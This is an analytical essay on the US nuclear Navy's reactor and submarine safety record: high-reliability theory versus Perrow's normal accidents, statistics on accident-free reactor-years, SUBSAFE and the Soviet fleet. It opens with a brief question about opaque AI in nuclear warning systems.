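# The nuclear Navy's safety practices and opaque AI in nuclear warning and command

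## The nuclear Navy and the dispute over high-reliability organisations

The United States Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955. It now has about 80 nuclear-powered ships, most of them submarines, and it says that none of them has ever had a reactor accident. Fourteen of the submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and stay hidden on patrol, so that an enemy who struck first should still expect retaliation. For about forty years, researchers who study organisations have argued over whether good management can make hazardous technology this safe, and they often cite the nuclear Navy as an example.

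If the Navy's safety comes mainly from how it chooses, trains and supervises people, others who handle dangerous technology can try to copy it, including military commands that want AI software to help interpret missile warnings. But many of the Navy's practices depend on somebody being able to ask "why?", and an AI model often can't give an answer that its users can check. If the safety comes mainly from the reactors themselves, others have less to copy.

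### Two organisations in one submarine

Naval Reactors, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, is the joint Navy and Department of Energy office responsible for every aspect of US naval nuclear propulsion. A statute that made a 1982 presidential order permanent puts it in charge of research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and final disposal, and of selecting, training and assigning the people involved. The office reports that a small headquarters staff makes all the major technical decisions and posts its own representatives in the laboratories, shipyards and contractors' plants (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

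Hyman Rickover built the nuclear Navy. In 1946, as a Navy captain, he went with a few colleagues to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology, and on 4 August 1948 the Navy made him head of a new Nuclear Power Branch. The next year he got the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled all American atomic work, to let him run the project for both. He backed two designs at once. USS *Nautilus*, the world's first nuclear submarine, put to sea in January 1955 with a reactor cooled by pressurised water, and USS *Seawolf* followed in 1957 with one cooled by liquid metal. Water proved the better choice for ships, and every American nuclear warship since has used it. Rickover stayed in charge until 1982.

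Rickover had reasons for caution unrelated to management theory. In the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a submarine officer who had worked with him early on recalls how many people in the Navy wanted to be rid of him. Even a small accident, of a kind every other industry had already had many times, would have ended his career, and a serious one would have delayed the whole project.

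Official counts of the fleet differ by a few ships. The $2.39 billion budget request for fiscal 2027, the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, covers 96 reactor plants, housed in vessels and sites that include 66 submarines, 11 aircraft carriers and 3 research and training platforms. The department's *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026) lists 69 submarines, 12 carriers and 3 moored training ships at the end of 2025.

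A different Navy office created the missile force. Strategic Systems Programs, as the office is now called, dates its founding to 17 November 1955, when President Eisenhower ordered the Navy to set up a Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn. According to *The Evolution of Strategic Systems Programs Across 70 years* (Hernandez, 2026), the original idea was to put the Army's liquid-fuelled Jupiter missile on a Navy vessel. After a year's work on solid propellant, the office persuaded the Navy to develop its own missile for a nuclear submarine. To get a boat quickly, the builders cut an attack submarine in half and put a missile section in the middle. The resulting submarine, USS *George Washington*, left on its first missile patrol on 15 November 1960.

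The Navy built 41 missile submarines in that first generation. Today it has 14, all Ohio-class, each able to carry 20 Trident II missiles. The vast majority of the country's deployed nuclear weapons are on these boats, according to Williams (2026), head of the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) describes the plan to replace the Ohio-class boats with 12 of a new class. The first was about 65 percent complete early this year, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy to receive first Columbia-class nuclear submarine in 2028* (2026).

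A missile submarine carries two hazardous technologies, each overseen by a different technical office. Naval Reactors is responsible for the propulsion plant, and Strategic Systems Programs for the missiles. The Navy's famous safety record concerns the reactors. They run every day, so the Navy gets constant evidence of how well it operates them, whereas no crew has ever fired one of the missiles in war. The United States has launched an operational ballistic missile with a live nuclear warhead only once, as a test, from USS *Ethan Allen* in the Pacific in May 1962.

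### Perrow's argument

The sceptical side of the dispute starts with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He started from the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania power station where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979.

The reactor at Three Mile Island was a pressurised-water plant, the same general type that the Navy uses. Such a plant has two closed loops of water. The primary loop carries heat away from the core, under enough pressure to stop the water boiling. In the steam generators it passes that heat to the secondary loop, whose water boils, drives the turbines as steam, condenses, and returns through feed pumps. In the accident, the feed pumps stopped. Within seconds, the secondary loop could no longer take away enough heat, pressure in the primary loop rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it.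 Perrow calls this *tight coupling*, meaning that one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that there is little time or room to correct an error.

Then the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's position. Water was escaping, but the gauge that operators used to judge how full the primary loop was went up, because steam was forming elsewhere in the loop and pushing water towards the gauge. The operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Nobody had planned for this combination of a stuck valve, a badly designed light and a normally reliable gauge, and nobody in the control room could see it. This is an example of *interactive complexity*, in which parts of a system can affect each other in ways that operators do not foresee or see.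 Perrow's summary was "The system caused the accident, not the operators", a line that the essay *High reliability organizations* takes as typical of his view.

Perrow thought that either property alone was manageable. A dam is tightly coupled, but few of its parts could interact unexpectedly. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but hardly any need a quick response. He thought that management couldn't make a system with both properties safe, because the two require opposite kinds of organisation. People on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise when interactions are unforeseen, but tight coupling leaves too little time for that and requires drilled responses under central control. In his view no organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once, so serious accidents are to be expected in these systems. He called them "normal" for that reason, not because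 they were frequent. He advised giving up nuclear weapons and nuclear power altogether.

### The Berkeley studies

The best-known reply came from the University of California, Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began a research project in the mid-1980s. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that recent disasters such as the 1984 chemical release at Bhopal in India had caught their attention, but that they decided to look for organisations that had every opportunity to fail and hadn't. They chose flight operations on the Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Managers from all three met for a day aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson* and found that they faced much the same problems.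 The researchers then relied on intensive case studies, because they didn't yet know enough to write a useful questionnaire.

Talking About Organizations' *Culture and High Reliability* credits Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts with coining "high reliability organization" in 1987. People usually mean by it an organisation that runs a hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures because of how it is organised. Rochlin's list of criteria, from 1993, is a little different:

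1. The organisation must keep up a high level of safety or reliability, or others will stop it operating.
2. It must also deliver a high level of performance and service.
3. Errors cost so much that it can't easily give up some safety for some extra output.
4. It is therefore reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error.
5. Its technology and surroundings are so complex that people have to manage events as they happen, with enough slack to deal with things they could foresee only in outline.
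6. When safety or service slips, outsiders notice and complain almost at once.

Most of the list describes pressures on an organisation, and a spotless record is not on it. Rickover's position in the 1950s fits the first and last items well.

The Berkeley group's field observations also bear on Perrow's dilemma. In routine work, decisions followed the hierarchy. In emergencies and at busy moments, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank, while managers watched and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. In *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, Roberts, Stout and Halpern found that men at even the lowest levels of two nuclear-powered carriers could make important decisions. If that is right, an organisation can be both centralised and decentralised, at different times. The group also saw constant training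 and much deliberate duplication. Carriers had twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered telephones, and under a "buddy system" a second crew member watched what the first one did.

Roberts acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. Researchers in the field have never agreed on a definition. Most of them pick organisations they already believe to be reliable, which statisticians call selecting on the dependent variable. This is a serious problem because we learn little from finding that every safe organisation in the sample trains constantly until someone checks whether the unsafe ones did too. The Berkeley group also studied only parts of organisations. Its Navy evidence came from flight operations, so it isn't direct evidence about the reactors that drove the ships. And the researchers knew little about how the practices they observed had come about. Roberts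 tells a story, which she calls apocryphal, about a US Army gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. One man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that he was holding the horses. She suspects that high-reliability organisations have drills like this too, and an observer who sees twenty practices and no accidents can't easily tell which practices contribute to safety.

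### Submarines enter the argument

Submarines entered this literature in 1995 with Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender's "Culture and high reliability organizations: The case of the nuclear submarine". They treated the submarine as the kind of system Perrow considered dangerous, but argued that he had left out culture. A crew that shares long training and common standards can make decisions locally that are much like those headquarters would want, so the formal hierarchy and the freedom to act support each other. On this view, Rickover contributed a way of behaving as well as a machine, and the two were equally important.

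The account is plausible, but it rests on a single case whose good outcome everyone knew in advance. That case can't separate the effect of the culture from the effect of the reactor design, since the same man imposed both. Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008) later studied American and Russian attack submarines between 1970 and 2000 in *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*. They asked how such an organisation can adopt new technology without disrupting what keeps it reliable. Their answer for the US Navy was to keep a stable platform and change it module by module.

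High-reliability theory only loosely matches the Navy's own explanation of its success. Weick and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe summarised the research as habits of attention, such as noticing weak signals of trouble, resisting easy explanations and deferring to expertise. *High reliability organizations* notes that their list omits several things other writers put first, including well-designed training and a safety executive who has real power and is independent of production. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program credits its success to strong central technical leadership, thorough training, conservatism in design and operation, and an insistence on excellence.

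### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tried to settle the dispute in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by testing both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. That history at first seems to support the optimists, since decades had passed without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations*, Sagan says the Berkeley group believed that a well-designed organisation could make up for its members' failings, and did not naively expect people to behave with perfect rationality. From their work he drew these conditions for safety: leaders who put it first, redundancy, authority for the people closest to the danger, a strong common culture with constant training, and learning from mistakes and near misses.

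He then searched the archives and found far more close calls than the public record showed. He concluded that normal accident theory explained them better, and that luck had played a larger part than officials admitted.

One of Sagan's cases shows why he distrusted redundancy, since the backup created a new way for the warning system to fail. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could check on the base if communications went dead. In January 1968 a bomber on that mission, with nuclear weapons aboard, crashed on the ice a few miles from the radar. The bombs' conventional explosives went off without a nuclear explosion. Sagan argued that a nuclear explosion could have silenced the base and removed the backup at the same moment, and commanders in the United States would have seen what they expected a Soviet attack to look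 like.

Sagan also added politics, which he thought both theories had played down. Units protect their own interests, and people who fear blame hide their mistakes, so the organisation learns less from its near misses than the optimists assume. The sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed the dispute the same year, under a title that pairs Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believes everything is for the best, with Stanley Kubrick's Dr Strangelove. Pangloss evidently represents the optimists. La Porte objected that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described what running such organisations takes and had never promised that they wouldn't fail.

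### What the Navy would have to refute

La Porte's protest makes it harder to say what claim the nuclear Navy is a counterexample to. Perrow claimed that serious accidents are to be expected in any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, however well people manage it. A counterexample would be a system that has both properties and has run without a serious accident for long enough that one was due. Perrow gave no accident rate, so it is hard to say how long that is. He can be read as saying that an accident will happen eventually, which no accident-free record could disprove. He can also be read as saying that good management makes little difference to the odds, and a long accident-free record could be evidence against that.

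"Serious accident" also needs defining. The Navy's claim is about reactors, but the Navy has lost nuclear submarines. The loss of USS *Thresher* in 1963 led to SUBSAFE, the programme that certifies a submarine's ability to stay watertight and recover from flooding.

A clean record on a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled would be evidence against Perrow, but it would support the high-reliability theorists only if the organisation was responsible for it. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes its reactors as small, relatively uncomplicated and inherently stable, and says they can withstand changes in operating conditions without immediate action by the operators. If that is accurate, the Navy may have avoided Perrow's dangerous category by choosing a reactor that doesn't belong in it, which would be consistent with his theory.

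## What the safety record shows

The case for the nuclear Navy is that its reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's 2025 handbook lists more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), more than 177 million miles steamed and 97 reactors in operation as of December 2024. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, a Navy release on DVIDS about an August 2025 retirement ceremony, gives a newer total of more than 7,700 reactor-years, from 273 reactors over the programme's history. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports that the mileage had passed 179 million by April 2026.

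The most often quoted figures are older. NASA (2003), which was studying the Navy's methods to improve its own, reported over 5,400 reactor-years and 128 million miles. The Navy had 103 reactors at the time.

Since 2003 the total has grown by about 100 reactor-years a year, and the Navy has had about 100 reactors throughout, so the total evidently includes a full year for each reactor, even when it is shut down for part of that year. Crews normally shut reactors down soon after mooring, and the reactors on an aircraft carrier average less than 15 percent of full power over the ship's life, according to the U.S. Government's *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety*, written to reassure Japan about visiting warships. Commercial power reactors run near full power. A year of naval operation is therefore a milder test of safety than a year at a power station, but it still involves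 risk, because a reactor that has been shut down still produces heat and crews can still cause an accident while refuelling it.

Some official counts conflict. NASA reported in 2003 that the programme had put 500 reactor cores into operation, but the programme's own count at the end of 2024 was 457. A running total can't fall, so the two counts presumably include different things.

### What counts as a reactor accident

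The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program states that there has "never been a reactor accident", nor any release of radioactivity that harmed human health or the environment. The statement does not include a definition of "reactor accident". The Navy's ships and bases do release small amounts of radioactivity. The Department of Energy puts these at less than 0.002 curie a year within 12 miles of shore since 1971, and up to 0.4 curie a year farther out since 1973. It compares the 0.4 curie to the natural radioactivity in a cube of seawater 100 yards on a side.

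The nearest thing to a definition of a reactor accident comes from official descriptions of how one would have to happen. Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments called fission products inside the fuel. The U.S. Government explains that these would have to get through the metal fuel, the welded system that holds the cooling water, the reactor compartment and the ship's hull to reach the public. A reasonable reading is that a reactor accident means damage to the core that lets fission products out of the fuel.

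The Navy sets a high bar for what counts as an accident. Civilian regulators grade events on an international scale from 1 to 7 and call the lowest three grades "incidents", so the public hears about trouble well short of a damaged core. The Navy has only one category, so an unplanned shutdown, a small leak of cooling water or a mistake caught in time would not change its count of zero.

The loss of USS *Thresher*, which killed 129 men, doesn't count as a reactor accident, although a reactor shutdown contributed to it. The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* gives the Navy's account, in which seawater from a failed pipe joint shorted an electrical panel and the reactor shut down. The shutdown protected the core but left the submarine without the propulsion it needed to climb.

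The wrecks of *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, the two American nuclear submarines that have sunk at sea, are the hardest tests the Navy's reactor fuel has had. *Thresher* lies in 8,500 feet of water and *Scorpion* in more than 10,000. Survey teams took samples near both hulls soon after the sinkings and went back several times, most recently in 1998. According to the Department of Energy, they found no sign of a release from the fuel, 35 years after *Thresher* sank and 30 years after *Scorpion* did. They did find low levels of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that forms in the cooling system when tiny flakes of worn pipe pass the core, but the highest reading was less than a tenth of the natural radioactivity in the same sediment. The surveys are good evidence that the fuel is durable but little evidence that the Navy manages safety well, because the fuel held after the submarines themselves had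 failed.

### Who checks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards provide outside review of each of the Navy's plant designs. The U.S. Government reports that they concluded the ships pose no undue risk to the public.

The Navy mostly oversees its own day-to-day operations. Naval Reactors posts representatives in the shipyards and sends inspectors from headquarters, and each yard has an audit group separate from the people who control radioactivity. NASA's team got a closer look than most outsiders, but Naval Reactors' director of reactor safety helped to write and verify the team's description of his organisation.

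The Navy's environmental record has the most independent checks. In 2025 the Navy analysed 1,306 samples of mud from 11 harbour areas and found cobalt-60 in none of them. Each year a Department of Energy laboratory rechecks at least nine samples from each harbour, although Naval Reactors is partly a Department of Energy office. Several states and the Japanese government also take their own samples. The Environmental Protection Agency used to survey the harbours in detail, but its latest reports date from 2005. Universities have also studied the workforce. Johns Hopkins University's 2022 study covered more than 370,000 shipyard workers. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program reports that neither this study nor earlier studies of submariners found cancer risks linked to radiation.

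All of this would detect a large release, but would probably miss core damage contained within an intact cooling system or an accident that a crew narrowly avoided. The public has to rely on Naval Reactors for information about those events.

Even so, the claim is probably true. The programme has trained more than 155,000 officers and enlisted sailors, most of whom have left the service, and a ship with a damaged core would have needed years of conspicuous and expensive repair, so somebody would very likely have talked. Near misses are much easier to keep quiet, and nobody outside the programme can say how many there have been.

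### What a zero can prove

Even if the count of zero accidents is exactly right, it only sets an upper limit on the accident rate. Suppose each reactor-year carries the same small chance *p* of an accident, independent of other years. The chance of no accident in *N* reactor-years is then (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is very close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. By convention, statisticians call a result surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting e^(−*pN*) equal to 0.05 gives *pN* = ln 20, or 2.996, so the highest accident rate that fits the record is about 3 divided by *N*. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when a drug trial turns up no cases of a side effect.

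| Period | Reactor-years with no accident | Highest accident rate that fits (95%) | Reactors in service | Average gap between accidents at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2003 | 5,400 | 1 in 1,800 reactor-years | 103 | 17 to 18 years |
| Up to the end of 2024 | 7,600 | 1 in 2,530 reactor-years | 97 | 26 years |
| 2003 to 2024 only | 2,200 | 1 in 730 reactor-years | 97 | 7 to 8 years |

The Navy's perfect record as of 2003 could therefore have come, with some luck, from reactors that averaged an accident every 17 or 18 years. With the totals for 2024, that interval becomes 26 years. At that rate, the Navy should have expected three accidents in its history and would have had a 1-in-20 chance of having none.

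These figures are worst cases, and the real rate may be far lower. A fleet that averaged one accident every 113 years would have had an even chance of the same clean record, so the record is not enough to tell such a fleet from one that could never have an accident.

The calculation also assumes that the risk has stayed constant, which is doubtful. By 2003 the Navy had built 27 different plant designs, and the people and shipyards have changed too. If only the years since 2003 are a good guide to today's Navy, the record rules out very little, as the last row of the table shows. But if the reactors of the 1950s were more dangerous than today's, a clean record that includes them is stronger evidence of safety than the calculation suggests.

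The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program claims that its standards and record surpass those of any other nuclear programme. That may be true of its standards, but the accident count alone doesn't establish it. The world's commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three famous accidents that destroyed or badly damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the Navy would have expected about one such accident in its 7,600 reactor-years, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. So a Navy no safer than the commercial industry could quite easily have had no such accidents. Naval reactors also had less opportunity to go wrong, since they are smaller and run at lower power.

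The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for commercial plants is less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. To demonstrate that rate from its operating record alone, the Navy would need 30,000 reactor-years without a damaged core, which would take its present fleet another 230 years. Confidence in a rate that low has to come from other evidence, such as analysis of the design, tests of the parts and the study of smaller failures.

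### SUBSAFE, before and after

The Navy has a better piece of evidence in SUBSAFE, the certification programme that followed the loss of *Thresher*, though it concerns pipes and hulls instead of reactors. NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), from the Navy command that designs and maintains its ships, counts 16 submarines that the United States lost outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963. Since then the Navy has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, in 1968, and she had no SUBSAFE certificate. (The Day has 16 losses before *Thresher*, which would make her the seventeenth, but the difference hardly matters.)

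The Navy lost 16 submarines in 48 years, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by now. The chance of losing only one or none would be less than one in 50 million, which is too small for luck to explain the change. Reactor safety can't be compared before and after in the same way, because the US Navy has run its reactors under Rickover's standards from the start.

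But comparing the safety record before and after SUBSAFE doesn't separate the program's effect from everything else that changed. The earlier period includes two world wars, when the Navy rushed new crews through training and had many more boats in the water. Its diesel-electric submarines spent much of their time on or near the surface, where ships could run into them, and carried large batteries that could give off explosive gas. Nuclear boats can stay at sea far longer, which gives them more chances to fail, but they are also much better machines.

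The Day notes that the causes of the early submarine losses included collisions and faulty torpedoes. SUBSAFE certifies hulls and seawater systems, so it can't explain much of any decline in accidents like these.

Narrower comparisons remove some of these problems. From the end of the Second World War until the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines in accidents: *Cochino* after battery explosions in 1949, *Stickleback* after a collision in 1958, and *Thresher*. At that rate it would have lost ten or eleven more since 1963, and the chance of losing only one would still be well under one in a thousand. However, of the three losses, only *Thresher*'s was clearly the kind of loss SUBSAFE was meant to prevent.

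Another comparison uses only nuclear submarines. American nuclear submarines had served about 76 boat-years by the day *Thresher* sank, calculated from the commissioning dates in the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's tables. They have served more than 5,000 boat-years since then and lost one more boat. The loss rate fell sharply, but the Navy started the programme because a submarine had just sunk, so the "before" period was bound to end with a loss. Results often improve after a reform that follows a disaster, whether or not the reform works, because disasters are rare.

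The Navy also changed the submarines themselves. It removed flexible pipe connections and the strainers that had iced up and blocked *Thresher*'s emergency air system, and it better protected vital electrical equipment from water. These repairs would have made submarines safer even without certification. Because the Navy made them as part of the same response, their effect can't be separated from that of certification.

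A claim about certified submarines can fairly leave out *Scorpion*, which was built before *Thresher*'s loss and lacked the design changes that followed it. But nobody knows why she sank, so her loss doesn't show what happens to a boat without certification. If a torpedo or a battery exploded, certification wouldn't have saved her.

The programme's effect is easier to see in one case. In January 2005 USS *San Francisco* ran into an undersea mountain in the Pacific and, despite severe damage to her bow, surfaced and returned to port. The admiral in charge of undersea warfare and the SUBSAFE director at the shipbuilder Electric Boat both told The Day that SUBSAFE was critical to her return. They are hardly neutral, but the programme is meant for this kind of emergency.

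The combined evidence for SUBSAFE is considerably stronger than the evidence from the reactor record. It shows that American submarines became much safer after 1963 and gives good reason to think that the reforms after *Thresher* were an important cause, but it can't show how much the certificates contributed.

### Accidents that don't count

*San Francisco*'s collision killed one sailor and injured most of the crew, but it appears in neither of the Navy's headline records because the reactor had no accident and the submarine didn't sink. In October 2021, USS *Connecticut* hit another undersea mountain, in the South China Sea, and 11 sailors suffered minor injuries. Navy investigators concluded that the crew could have prevented the collision, and the Navy removed the captain, his second-in-command and the senior enlisted sailor. Neither record includes USS *Greeneville*'s 2001 collision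 with a Japanese training ship, which killed nine people on the other vessel.

The Navy's statement that it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine also depends on a narrow meaning of "lost," which excludes USS *Miami* because she burned in a dry dock. A shipyard worker set fire to her during an overhaul in 2012, and the Navy chose to scrap her because repairs would have cost too much. She left service in March 2014, less than 24 years after entering it.

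Counts that define accidents more broadly are far larger. *Naval Accidents 1945–1988*, published by William Arkin and Joshua Handler in 1989, lists more than 1,200 accidents in the world's major navies, including collisions, fires, groundings and sinkings. Most had nothing to do with reactors, and many involved ships without any, so the total doesn't disprove the claims made for Naval Reactors. The total depends so much on the definition that a critic who counts every mishap at sea and an admiral who counts only damaged reactor cores can both be accurate about the same fleet. Neither count would include falsified records unless something had broken as a result.

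The groundings are also evidence about why the reactors have been safe. With few exceptions, the officers who navigate American submarines have also trained to run their reactors, so they have passed the same selection and learned the same habits. If those habits were enough by themselves, submarines would probably have a nearly clean navigation record too, and they don't. Part of the reason may be that navigation is harder to control, since the seabed isn't engineered and much of it is poorly charted. But that also suggests that Naval Reactors has benefited from controlling the reactors as well as the people who run them. *San Francisco*'s reactor remained in use after the Navy took her out of fleet service in 2022 and converted her into a moored training ship for reactor operators.

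### The Soviet fleet

The Soviet Navy provides a comparison that the American reactor record lacks. It also put pressurised-water reactors in most of its nuclear submarines, but it had several fatal reactor accidents. In July 1961 the reactor on the missile submarine K-19 lost its cooling water. It had no backup cooling system, so sailors entered the reactor compartment and built one from spare pipe. Eight of them died of radiation within weeks. In 1968 part of the core overheated on K-27, an experimental submarine with a liquid-metal reactor, and nine men died. In August 1985 a shipyard crew was refuelling a submarine at a pier in Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, when a mistake in lifting the reactor lid set off an uncontrolled chain reaction. The explosion killed ten people. The reactor had been shut down in port, as American reactors are much of the time.

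Bierly, Gallagher and Spender's study compares American and Russian attack submarines. *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations*, a short Oxford University Press essay on the same comparison, counts at least 15 major Soviet accidents after 1963 in which the Soviets lost a submarine or its reactor suffered major damage. One boat, K-429, sank twice. The essay credits the US Navy with "no accidents" in the same period apart from the unexplained loss of *Scorpion*, but that loss meets the essay's own definition of a major accident. Counting only accidents after 1963 also leaves out the loss of *Thresher*.

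Even with *Scorpion* included, the difference is too large to put down to chance. If the two fleets had run equal risks, 16 accidents would split 15 to 1 or worse against the Soviets about once in 4,000 tries. The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines, about 250 to the United States' roughly 200, but that isn't nearly enough to explain the gap, and Soviet boats generally spent less of their time at sea. Because of Soviet secrecy, Soviet accidents are more likely to be undercounted than overcounted.

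One navy ran pressurised-water reactors at sea without a reactor accident, while another had fatal accidents with the same general type of reactor. The reactor type was therefore not enough to make submarines safe, and how the two countries designed, built or operated their submarines made a difference.

The count is poor evidence about reactors alone because it combines damaged cores with sinkings from any cause. The Russian submarine *Kursk*, for example, sank in 2000 after a torpedo exploded. All 118 men aboard died, but her reactors shut down and did not leak. By the US Navy's definition, neither *Kursk* nor *Thresher* had a reactor accident.

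The Oxford University Press essay gives four reasons for the better American record. People in the American system shared information more freely, so they could adjust one part of a submarine to changes in another. Power was more widely spread, which held back radical designs. Senior officers had to deal with shipyards and Congress as well as the Navy. Finally, Rickover pushed hard for safety and left a strong safety culture behind him. All four are plausible, but we can't tell from two fleets how much each one mattered. A military command can't create a body like Congress, for example, and only the last of the four would be easy for another organisation to copy.

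The two navies also had different needs. The United States needed its attack submarines mainly to hunt other submarines, and could improve a good design a little at a time. The Soviets needed to threaten American aircraft carriers as well, and they took bigger risks with new technology because they were trying to catch up. Their Alfa-class submarines had liquid-metal-cooled reactors, were very fast and could dive very deep. The boats were so unreliable that by 1990 the Soviets had retired all but one, which they refitted with a conventional reactor. Rickover had tried a liquid-metal reactor in *Seawolf* three decades earlier and had gone back to water-cooled reactors.

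## Reactor design that gives operators time

Design may be one reason the American reactor record is so much better than the Soviet one. NASA reports that Naval Reactors relies on six physical defences: self-regulation, large margins, long response time, redundancy, operator backup and fail-safe design. A diagram adapted from the psychologist James Reason shows each defence as a barrier with holes, in which an accident happens only if the holes line up.

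Several of these defences also slow an accident down. A crew that has misread the plant can still recover if conditions change slowly enough for them to notice. Perrow's theory is about systems that don't give operators this time, so the Navy's record is evidence against the theory only if its reactors are that kind of system.

### A core that regulates itself

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms. The neutrons come out fast, but slow ones are far more likely to split uranium. In a pressurised-water reactor, the neutrons slow down by hitting hydrogen in the cooling water.

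Water expands as it heats up, which leaves less hydrogen around the fuel. Fewer neutrons slow down, so fewer atoms split and the power falls. Cooler water has the opposite effect. If a ship speeds up, its turbines use more steam, the steam generators take more heat out of the water, and the water returns to the core cooler. The power then rises, without anyone moving a control rod, until the core makes about as much heat as the turbines use.

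Engineers use a quantity called reactivity, which is zero when the chain reaction is steady, positive when it is growing and negative when it is dying away. Suppose that each degree Celsius of warming in the reactor's water lowers reactivity by 0.0003, a plausible figure for a commercial plant (the Navy's figures are secret). If an operator pulls a control rod out slightly, adding 0.0015, the power climbs and the water warms. After 5 degrees of warming the two effects cancel, since 5 × 0.0003 = 0.0015, and the power settles back to roughly what the turbines are using. Without the temperature effect, the power would keep climbing until somebody put the rod back.

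The Chernobyl reactor behaved differently. It used graphite to slow its neutrons, and its water mainly absorbed them, so boiling the water away increased the power.

Self-regulation can't stop a power surge that happens much faster than the water can warm, like the one at Chazhma Bay. It also doesn't remove the heat that fission products in the fuel give off after the chain reaction stops. Three Mile Island's reactor regulated itself in the same way as a naval one and shut down about eight seconds into the accident, but this decay heat still partly melted the core. Decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown and a little over 1 percent an hour later. At Three Mile Island, that was roughly 170 megawatts at first and more than 30 an hour later.

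A smaller core that has been running at low power produces much less decay heat after shutdown, so its crew has more time to restore cooling. Naval cores are small and usually run well below full power. This probably explains much of the "long response time" on NASA's list, though the Navy doesn't publish how long its crews would have.

### Room for mistakes

Rickover (1979) explained his approach to a House subcommittee eight weeks after Three Mile Island, in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*. He declined to judge the accident because not all the facts were known and the question of who would pay might go to court, but he said that naval plants differed significantly from plants like Three Mile Island.

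A warship's reactor must withstand shocks far greater than the earthquakes that civilian designers plan for, and change power much faster than a civilian reactor. When a power station shuts down, other stations can supply its customers, but a submarine whose reactor shuts down under water may be close to an enemy and unable to surface. The design therefore has to avoid needless shutdowns as well as damage to the core.

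Rickover built a large margin into almost every part of the plant, meaning that each part could withstand much more than it had to. He set limits for the worst credible circumstances instead of the probable ones. He wanted the plant to get through expected disturbances without the operators having to act immediately. He also kept the systems simple so that the crew could control them directly with little automation, which is reasonable only if the crew has time to think.

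Rickover insisted that engineers build in this conservatism from the start. Otherwise they would have to add systems to compensate, and the added complexity would make the plant less reliable. Perrow made a similar complaint about safety devices five years later, but he concluded that society should give up nuclear power, whereas Rickover wanted engineers to begin with a more generous design.

Generous designs are heavy and expensive. Rickover said he had reviewed many proposals for smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors, and that all of them gave up sound engineering for better theoretical performance. He also refused to reduce radiation shielding. Removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would have made it only 2 percent lighter and exposed the crew to ten times as much radiation.

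The remaining defences deal with broken parts and crew mistakes. Redundancy means having a spare, such as a second pump, so that one failure neither damages the reactor nor shuts it down. Naval Reactors doesn't let crews put off repairing a failed part even when the spare works, since the design depends on having both. Fail-safe design means that a failed part leaves the plant in a safe condition, such as a control rod that drops into the core when it loses electrical power. Operator backup means that crew members have time to catch one another's mistakes.

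### Alarms

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) called the accident the worst in the history of commercial nuclear power. NASA reports that more than 50 alarms were active in the control room before the accident began. About 100 more came on at the start, so the operators faced about 150 alarms out of some 800. An alarm that is always on gives operators no information and makes a new one harder to notice.

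Naval Reactors strictly limits alarms and warnings to those that need a response from the operator. Its plants don't routinely run with uncorrected alarms, and the crew must tell the commanding officer about any unexpected alarm they can't clear. So when an alarm comes on, the operators can assume that something has changed and they need to act. Crews can keep to this policy only if they repair faults promptly, which takes time and money. A company that loses income whenever its plant stops has more reason to put up with a nuisance alarm.

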